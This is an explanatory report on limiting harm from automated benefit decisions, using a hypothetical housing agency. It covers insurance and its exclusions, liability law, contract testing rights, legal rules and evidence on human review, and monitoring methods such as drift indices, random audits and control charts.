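Insurance can pay for a loss when the vendor cannot, provided that the policy covers it. Honigman explains that general liability policies typically exclude professional technology services, while cyber policies focus on data breaches and network security. Technology errors and omissions insurance is designed for technology suppliers, so it probably would not cover an agency that only uses the technology. The vendor may have such a policy, but these policies often exclude losses from false outputs, copyright infringement and the disclosure of data.

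Exclusions have become more explicit. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US market, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from 2026. They remove cover for generative AI losses involving bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation). Honigman notes that the definition of generative AI includes almost any machine-based system that can produce text, images, audio, video or code, and that several major insurers have adopted these exclusions or similar ones. Some policies for company directors now also have optional AI exclusions.

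A buyer can easily miss these gaps. Contracts often require the vendor to name the customer as an "additional insured", which lets the customer claim on the vendor's policy. If that policy excludes AI errors, the customer isn't covered for them either. The housing agency would need to read the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate of insurance.

Honigman cites early reports that one in five commercial insurers had an AI-related loss in 2025, and that only about half of those losses were fully covered. Much of the firm's account comes from a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, with MIT and the AI insurance start-up Testudo. Insurance businesses stand to gain if companies worry about gaps in their cover, though the new exclusions are real.

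Standalone AI insurance is new and has had limited uptake, according to Honigman. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began to offer cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI products that perform worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the model, and the policy pays for certain losses if the model's performance then deteriorates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents.

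The best argument for insurance as a way to reduce harm is that insurers can require tests. An insurer with hundreds of customers can learn which faults lead to claims and charge more to vendors that do not repair them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company set a precedent in 1866, when it began combining boiler insurance with inspections. An AI insurer could do similar checks for small agencies that lack the staff to do them.

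The effect of insurance depends on what the policy covers. If 10% of the housing system's refusals were wrong when the insurer tested it and 15% were wrong a year later, a policy against deterioration might cover only the additional 500 wrong refusals, because the insurer had accepted the original 1,000 as normal performance. Insurers also pay only when someone claims. If 5% of households claim, repairing the payslip fault cuts expected payments by only €40,000 a year, so even a perfectly informed insurer could not offer a larger discount without losing money. Nobody has yet shown that insured AI systems make fewer errors than comparable uninsured ones.

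### Liability that stays with the agency or vendor

A contract between the agency and the vendor does not remove a household's rights against either of them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal similarly held the airline liable to a customer for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. The tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

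An indemnity might have let the airline recover the C$812 from a supplier, but the airline would still have had to answer Moffatt's claim. The case is a useful illustration but not a strong precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a vendor's liability. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and alleged that its screening tools discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, but they show that vendors as well as their customers can be sued over hiring tools. Employers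 remain responsible for their own hiring decisions.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will give injured people new rights against manufacturers. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 settled that date, so a product first supplied on 9 December is covered. The deadline for national laws is also 9 December. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, while 12 countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

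Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if a company fails to do so or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules could help claimants who have no access to a vendor's software or test results.

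But the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. A household whose only loss is €2,000 in benefit cannot claim under it. Someone who developed a recognised psychological illness after an eviction might have a claim, but would first have to show that the housing system was defective under the directive's safety-based definition. National law governs most other claims, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that might have made some of them easier to prove.

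Where the directive applies, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, but companies can still arrange who bears the final cost. If two companies are liable and one pays, it may seek reimbursement from the other, subject to national law. However, a manufacturer that builds a small software maker's component into its product can agree to give up its right to recover from that maker. The housing agency should be careful about changing the software, because someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service may count as its manufacturer.

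Financial arrangements do not transfer regulatory duties either. The agency could pay the vendor to draft its fundamental rights assessment, but Article 27 of the AI Act would still make the agency responsible for completing it.

### Contract rights to test the system

Some contract terms are more useful to claimants than an indemnity because they help the customer find errors early. One of ArentFox Schiff's sample clauses makes the vendor liable if outputs fall short of agreed accuracy measures, and requires the customer's written approval before the vendor changes the underlying language model. The housing agency could add its own error limit and a duty to repair any fault that causes errors to exceed it.

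The US government has adopted some testing rights of this kind. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of federal purchasing, has had a standard clause for contracts involving large language models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data, and it overrides conflicting vendor terms. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, with formal rulemaking to follow.

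*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause limits a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause to 25% of the affected order, or $75,000 on a $300,000 order. The limit applies to the cost of removing the system, not to compensation for people it harmed.

The testing rights are more substantial. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can test the system in the configuration its staff use, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools. The contractor must report a change within seven days of identifying that it has materially degraded performance or weakened safeguards. People may already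 have received wrong decisions by the time the contractor reports the problem.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. If another company controls the model, the contractor need only pass on notice of the model's retirement within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available.

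The government may also test for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that different people could interpret this phrase very differently. She supported testing for bias but wanted requirements that contractors could understand. A vendor cannot easily prepare for a test whose pass mark depends on an official's politics, whereas it can fix a payslip fault once somebody shows it the errors.

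A similar clause would give the housing agency enough cases to test a major update, but little time. In 30 days the system would produce about 820 refusals, and experts could sample 400 of them. Checking the sample would take 800 hours, the same as the test before launch, or about five people working full time for the month. If the agency had not arranged for those people in advance, the old model could become unavailable before the agency knew whether the new one was worse.

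## Human review of individual decisions

A human reviewer can correct a mistaken refusal before a household misses its rent, whereas an indemnity pays out only after the household has lost money and filed a claim. Lawmakers have relied heavily on reviewers to correct errors in time, but reviewers often miss errors and sometimes add new ones.

### Where a person can step in

A housing officer could review every refusal of benefit before the letter goes out, so that a household loses nothing if the officer notices a mistake. Reviewing only the refusals that households appeal takes less work, but a family may have gone weeks without benefit by the time an officer looks at the case. A manager could also monitor the error rate across all claims and suspend or change the system, without deciding individual cases.

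Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that organisations often need more than one of these layers. An officer who corrects one misread payslip cannot retrain the software, and a developer who watches monthly averages will not notice an error in one family's case. The researchers judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a harder test than whether a person was present.

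Appeals help only the people who make them. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that any right to human review on request puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it.

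### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A public housing agency would normally need a law authorising automated refusals.

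The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an officer who clicks "confirm" on every refusal is technically involved. European data protection authorities responded with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The housing agency could not safely assume that an officer's signature takes its refusals outside Article 22.

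In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer included the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks end.

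Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or disregard an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For benefit decisions, both articles apply from 2 December 2027. Neither requires a person to approve each refusal, so the agency could comply with both and still need to change its procedure under the GDPR.

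UK law became more permissive on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D replaced the UK's version of Article 22 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition towards permission with safeguards. An organisation may make significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement" if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the medical details in a disabled tenant's claim.

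The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes what "meaningful" review might require in its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the draft, the reviewer needs the training to understand the system, the authority to change its decision and the relevant facts of the case. The review must happen before the organisation applies the decision, and occasional spot checks are not enough. If officers in a British housing agency checked one refusal in five, the other four would still be solely automated and would need all the safeguards.

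### What review would achieve in the housing example

Suppose the housing agency has officers review all 10,000 refusals before the letters go out. At ten minutes each, this takes about 1,670 hours a year, the work of one full-time officer, who costs €50,000. Assume the reviewers reverse 40% of the wrong refusals and 3% of the right ones. The table compares the present system with a better one that also refuses 10,000 claims but gets only 500 of them wrong.

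| | Present system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers reverse | 400 | 200 |
| Right refusals that reviewers reverse by mistake | 270 | 285 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 600 | 300 |
| All errors after review | 870 | 585 |

Under the present system, review saves households €800,000 a year, 16 times its cost. But 270 of the 670 reversals are mistakes. If each mistake leads to a payment of €2,000, the agency pays €540,000 to people not entitled to it.

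With the better system, the same reviewers increase the total number of errors from 500 to 585. They still catch 40% of the wrong refusals, but there are fewer to catch and more correct refusals to reverse by mistake. Review reduces total errors only when there are more than about 700 wrong refusals in 10,000. An agency could reasonably accept more errors in total, because an overpayment usually does less damage than an eviction. But it should make that choice knowingly and measure its reviewers' accuracy again whenever the system improves.

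The reviewers see none of the system's 90,000 approvals, so they cannot correct any wrong ones. Appeals could correct some of the remaining 600 wrong refusals, but if 30% of those households appealed and won, as in the earlier example, 420 would still go without their money.

The share of refusals that reviewers reverse is a poor measure of their work. Green notes that some official guidance treats near-constant agreement with a system as a sign that the decisions are really automated. That is a sensible warning sign, but a high reversal rate does not show that reviewers are finding the errors. If 1,000 of 10,000 refusals were wrong, a reviewer who reversed 1,000 at random would have a 10% reversal rate but would correct only about 100 of the wrong ones.

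### How people respond to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a housing officer to overlook a missing childcare deduction because the system did not flag it, or to uphold a refusal even though the payslip on the screen contradicts the system's income figure. Green cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

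People can also make the wrong corrections. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova with 292 students at a Swiss technical university. The students predicted other people's maths results using estimates from a statistical model or from other people. When they could adjust an estimate, their changes made it less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones. The task was unfamiliar to them, and an experienced claims officer might do better.

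For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs applying for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well in an earlier task. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

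The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, even though the researchers had warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate. But even when an AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

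The advice still affected who was chosen. Participants without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. Bias against Italian applicants also appeared with the generic AI. People can therefore ignore much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias. The task was artificial, since applicants did sums or played a trust game, but the participants were the kind of people organisations would appoint as overseers.

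### Whether review improves decisions

Judges in the United States are the best-studied reviewers outside the laboratory because they have used risk scores for years. The scores estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. In the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see one.

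Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on the scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence fell over time. Green had also observed that judges often override the scores, but emphasised studies in which judges jailed people whose scores favoured release, or treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Even if frequent overrides show that judges are acting independently, they are not evidence of better decisions.

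*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that bankers did about as well as the AI they were checking. At a large German savings bank, 27 bankers each assessed ten personal loans before and after seeing an AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were three percentage points less accurate. With so few bankers, that difference could easily be chance, and the result is consistent with either a small improvement over the AI or a loss of several points.

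The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mainly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. In one experiment it covered, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate (*From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, 2026).

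An agency deciding whether to give its officers an AI tool should compare officers who have the tool with officers who do not. If it already has a system that can decide alone and wants to know whether adding an officer would make the decisions more accurate, it needs to know how the system performs alone, which most studies do not measure.

Results also varied widely between studies, which the averages don't show. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Extraction errors are less likely to explain the main result because it agrees with the earlier meta-analysis.

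### When reviewers help

The relative skill of the person and the AI explains part of the disagreement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the earlier meta-analysis, people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will tend to reverse too many correct decisions, and this will happen in more kinds of work as AI systems improve.

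Even a less accurate reviewer may have information that the system lacks, but it helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts of it matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges seemed to make good use of details in the case file, and were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

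Whether the reviewer can check the answer also matters. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime or a borrower will default. Worledge and colleagues studied a question that a court clerk can look up, which is whether a debt collector filed the right documents. When a defendant does not respond to a claim, the court may grant a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

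The researchers built an AI assistant that checked each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. In the 18 cases where the amount should have been lower, assisted students noticed the problem 94% of the time, compared with 61% for students working alone. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have noticed.

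This is encouraging for the housing agency, because an officer can also check a wrong income figure against a document. But the study gives stronger evidence that AI can help people than that people can improve on AI. The assisted students were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also included few defective cases, and the students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four.

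The study may also help explain why researchers disagree about whether explanations help. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, while Vaccaro and colleagues find that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Their comparison does not establish cause, because studies with explanations may differ in other ways. An explanation such as "income above the limit" can make a wrong refusal sound convincing, whereas a highlighted payslip next to the system's income figure lets the officer see the mistake.

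Vaccaro and colleagues also find better results when people and AI do different parts of the work. The housing system could extract figures from standard payslips while officers handled self-employed claimants' accounts, instead of both making the same decision in turn.

### Designing the reviewer's job

The agency first has to choose which cases to review. Suppose that 2,000 of the refusals involve two employers, self-employment or blurred photographs, and that 600 of the 1,000 wrong refusals are among them. In the same 1,670 hours, an officer could spend 50 minutes on each. If the extra time raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, the officer would correct 420 wrong refusals, slightly more than by looking quickly at all 10,000. But the other 400 wrong refusals would get no review, and the 8,000 unreviewed refusals would legally count as solely automated decisions. Selecting cases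 this way also finds only the kinds of error the agency already knows about.

The agency could also ask the officer to calculate the income from the documents and record a provisional decision before seeing the system's answer. An officer who opens a file marked "refuse: income too high" is likely to look for evidence of high income. Green cites experiments in which making a provisional decision first improved results. The bankers in the German study worked in this order, and then saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation. The provisional decision also leaves a record of cases where the officer changed a right answer to match the system's wrong one.

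Formal authority to reverse a refusal has little effect if it is inconvenient to use. If upholding a refusal takes one click but reversing it takes a written justification and a supervisor's approval, a tired officer will uphold more often. The agency could require a short reason for either decision. It should also judge officers on the quality of their decisions, because a target for the number of files closed rewards them for reading each file less thoroughly.

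Training should cover the system's known faults, with real examples such as a weekly payslip it misread as monthly. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted better guidance on when to override an AI, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. The centre's summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

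The agency can collect such data by seeding errors, which means mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. The housing agency could take 200 past refusals that experts had found wrong and 200 that they had found right, and add them to the officers' files over a year. This would take about 67 hours. The agency would remove the test cases before any letters went out, and tell staff in advance that it was running tests.

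If the officers caught 80 of the 200 errors, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, with a margin of about seven percentage points. The 200 correct refusals would show how often officers reversed decisions they should have left alone. A single month would contain only about 17 seeded errors, so a fall from seven catches to four could easily be due to chance. The test also covers only the kinds of error that experts already recognise, and finding others would require a random audit of past decisions.

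### When there are too few reviewers

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff and contractors for it. He was talking about AI agents that do IT work, not about decisions on benefits, and he wanted to give the agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

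The shortage also affects decisions about individuals. The Los Angeles court sends as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff for review, which takes 2,000 hours at four minutes each. Research assistants who applied the researchers' guidelines to the audited cases averaged 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, the court's reviews would take about 7,050 hours and require roughly three more full-time reviewers.

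An agency can report that every decision was reviewed even when it has too few reviewers. Suppose the housing agency's refusals rise from 10,000 to 12,500 after a change in the benefit rules, and it still has one reviewer. The average time per file falls from ten minutes to eight, but every refusal still carries an officer's name, and the agency can still report that a person reviewed 100% of them. It might detect any resulting decline in review quality by seeding files with known errors and measuring the share the reviewer catches.

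The agency could limit each reviewer to 40 files a day, which allows ten minutes per file. Refusals above the limit would wait, and the agency would pay provisional benefit in the meantime. This would cost the agency money whenever it had too few reviewers, so managers would have a reason to hire another or improve the system. Without a limit, the shortage harms households instead, because reviewers don't have time to notice errors.

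If AI assistance saved the same proportion of time on housing claims as it did in the law students' experiment, the yearly review would take about 1,240 hours instead of 1,670, and the agency could spend the difference on difficult files. But if the assistant shared the benefit system's weaknesses, it might misread the same payslips and appear to the officer to confirm the system's result.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

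Green argues more broadly that governments have asked reviewers to do a job that the evidence shows they cannot do. Green draws on 41 laws, policies and official documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. The ICO's draft criteria now partly define it, but a reviewer could meet all of them and still miss most errors.

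Green also argues that ineffective review can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and then shifts the blame to junior staff when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The investigation was poor, but the officers had not chosen the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

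Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm was suitable and provide evidence that any planned human review worked. The agency would publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the justification had undergone public review and received democratic approval. This goes further than Article 27 of the AI Act, which does not require deployers to wait for permission.

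The housing agency might get the evidence from a trial with seeded errors. It would have to publish that its reviewers caught 40% of wrong refusals and reversed 3% of right ones. Elected councillors could then decide whether to accept the remaining 600 wrong refusals a year or insist that the vendor repair the payslip fault first. A promise that "an officer reviews every refusal" would not give them enough information to decide.

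There are two good objections. Green wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of research showed people could not reliably oversee algorithms, but this claim now looks too sweeping. Much of that research concerned predictions, while the default judgment study suggests that people do better when they can check the answer against documents. Public approval can also fail, because councillors may lack the time or expertise to question a technical report, and an agency can write one that nobody understands.

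Neither objection defeats Green's main proposal that an agency should have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on their review. Institutional oversight would decide whether an agency may use a system at all, but human reviewers would still be needed for individual cases.

### Being heard

Some reasons for human review do not depend on average accuracy. Suppose a woman has left a violent partner and claims housing benefit for a room whose lease is in a friend's name. The system refuses the claim because the names do not match. If the rules allow it, an officer could phone her, accept a letter from a women's refuge and grant it. Such cases are too rare to affect the results of a test of 400 refusals, and the software may have no field for the relevant fact.

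Green points out that governments adopt algorithms to apply rules consistently, then add people to make exceptions, and that these aims conflict. If officers make exceptions freely, two families in the same position may get different decisions. The agency can reduce this risk by publishing the grounds for an exception and recording each use of them, but it can eliminate the risk only by removing officers' discretion.

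People may also want to contest a decision when the system has followed its instructions perfectly. A claimant who argues that a student loan should not count as income is disputing the rules, and is entitled to put that argument to someone who can answer it. Under the UK's new safeguards, the rights to make representations and to contest a decision are separate from the right to human intervention. A hearing can be valuable even to someone who loses, because they learn the reason and know that somebody considered what they said.

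A reviewer's presence can also make people trust a decision more than they should. In the second part of the savings-bank study, Yang and colleagues gave investment advice to 130 customers. Customers told that the advice came from a banker working with AI were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow it than those told it came from AI alone. Those who believed it came only from a banker followed it about as often. Another experiment, conducted online, suggested that the cause was emotional trust rather than a belief that the advice was better. The bankers had not made the advice significantly more accurate.

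In that study, following the advice left customers better off. But a household told that "an officer has reviewed your claim" may trust a wrong refusal and give up an appeal it would have won. The agency should use that sentence only if the officer read the documents and could have changed the result. The letter should also explain how to appeal, and a different officer should hear the appeal.

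## Monitoring a system in use

An officer who reviews one refusal may correct it without noticing that similar refusals have become more common. The housing agency has to keep measuring the system after launch to notice that. Next year's claimants may have different jobs and fall under different benefit rules, and the vendor may have changed the software since the agency tested it.

### What to measure

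The NIST study *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, AI 800-4) divides monitoring into six categories. The table's last column gives invented examples for the housing agency.

| Category | Question | What the housing agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of refusals that experts find wrong |
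| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Downtime, and claims stuck in a queue |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether claimants understand their refusal letters |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Forged payslips that the system accepted |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Refusals sent without a reason or appeal details |
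| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Debt and evictions among refused households |

Computers record downtime automatically, but someone has to reopen a file to find out whether a claim was wrongly refused. An agency can easily end up with a detailed chart of downtime and no figure for wrong refusals. Participants in NIST's workshops called this the streetlight effect, searching where data is easy to get. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If the agency judged its head of claims by the number of successful appeals, the head could lower that number by making it harder to appeal.

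### What practitioners told NIST

The researchers began with 23 papers, later expanded the set to 87, and held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. These add up to 216, although the study gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by monitoring category and kind of problem.

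Participants said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Some were unsure what to do when they detected an anomaly. They also wanted ways to set a performance baseline and decide how large a deviation should prompt action. Developers and deployers shared little information about faults, partly because nobody rewarded them for doing so.

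Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, including how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. For example, housing claimants might learn to describe their work in the words that get claims approved.

The study provides a good list of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how common each problem is or test whether any kind of monitoring reduces errors. Different participants might have listed different problems. The study also concentrates on generative AI. One of the papers it cites suggests that useful methods may already exist in research that describes them in other terms. Two of the most useful methods for the housing agency come from credit scoring and factory quality control.

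### Detecting drift in the claims

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in the link between its inputs and the right answer, that alters its performance. Lenders commonly look for changes in their applicants with the population stability index. The agency sorts claims into categories, compares each category's share of the total at launch with its share now, and adds up the following for all categories:

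(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change.

In the housing example, assume that more people have taken a second job since launch.

| Claimant's work | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
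| One employer | 70% | 65% | 0.0037 |
| Two employers | 4% | 9% | 0.0405 |
| Self-employed | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| No earnings | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.044 |

The index is well within the stable range. But if the vendor has not repaired the payslip fault, the system still wrongly refuses one in ten claims from people with two employers. Those claims have increased from 4,000 to 9,000 a year, so the fault now causes 900 wrong refusals a year instead of 400. If total refusals stay at 10,000, the share that is wrong rises from 10% to 15%, and households lose another €1 million a year.

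The index can also give a false alarm. If the share of claims that people submit in the evening rose from 20% to 50%, the index would be 0.42, even if the time of day had no effect on errors. And it would miss a change in the benefit rules that altered the right answers but not the claims.

The agency would do better to track the groups that its impact assessment identified as at risk. Claims from people with two employers would rise from about 77 a week to 173, an increase that anyone looking at the weekly count would notice. These counts cover every claim and can be made without an expert, but they cannot show whether the decisions are right.

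### Random audits and control charts

To measure errors directly, the agency can take a random sample of refusals each week and have experts decide those cases afresh, without seeing the system's reasons. Even if nothing has changed, the number of errors in the sample will vary by chance. A control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, helps distinguish this variation from a real change. The agency plots each week's error rate and investigates when it rises above a limit, usually three standard errors above the normal rate.

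For 50 refusals and a normal error rate of 10%, one standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50) = 0.042

or 4.2 percentage points. The limit is therefore about 22.7%, which means that the chart signals when at least 12 of the 50 refusals are wrong. While the true rate stays at 10%, this happens by chance only about once every six years. If the rate rises to 15%, the chance of a signal is still only about 6% in any week, so the average wait is 16 weeks.

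The rise adds about ten wrong refusals a week. The table compares two audit sizes, assuming, as before, that two experts each spend an hour on every case, at a cost of about €60 per case.

| | 50 refusals a week | 150 refusals a week |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Wrong refusals needed for a signal | 12 | 27 |
| Weekly chance of a signal at the new rate | 6% | 18% |
| Average wait for a signal | 16 weeks | Five to six weeks |
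| Extra wrong refusals in that time | About 150 | About 50 |
| Yearly cost of the audit | €156,000 | €468,000 |

These waits are averages. With 50 cases a week, the agency has a one in ten chance of waiting more than 35 weeks.

Tripling the audit costs another €312,000 a year and would spare households about 100 wrong refusals, worth €200,000, each time the error rate rose this much. A cheaper way to speed up detection is to lower the limit. With a limit of two standard errors, ten wrong refusals out of 50 are enough to trigger a signal, and the average wait falls to about five weeks. False alarms rise to about one every nine months, but the faster detection is well worth it if each false alarm takes only a few days of extra checking.

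Combining weeks also makes a change easier to detect. After eight weeks at the new rate, the agency would have checked 400 cases, for which the three-standard-error limit is 14.5%. The combined result would have about a 58% chance of exceeding that limit, while a chart of separate weeks would have only a 40% chance of signalling by then. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is a refinement of this idea that adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to signal a change.

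If the experts check refusals before the letters go out, they can correct the errors they find. At the normal error rate, 50 cases a week would include about 260 wrong refusals a year, and correcting them would save households €520,000, more than three times the cost of the audit. The agency would still have to record the system's original decisions, or the corrections would hide its true error rate.

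### Comparing groups

The agency can calculate each group's refusal rate from its own records without an audit. Suppose it refuses 18% of claims from people with two employers and 10% of claims overall. The gap does not prove that the system is wrong, because they may have higher incomes, but the agency can use it to decide which refusals to review.

If the payslip fault explains ten of the 18 percentage points, more than half of those refusals are wrong. An audit of 50 of them would find about 28 errors, enough to identify a serious fault in one week. A general audit of the same size would take months on average to detect the rise. Agencies need both kinds, because a targeted audit finds faults only in the groups someone has thought to check. Equal refusal rates do not prove fairness, since the agency could refuse two groups equally often but make most of its mistakes in one of them.

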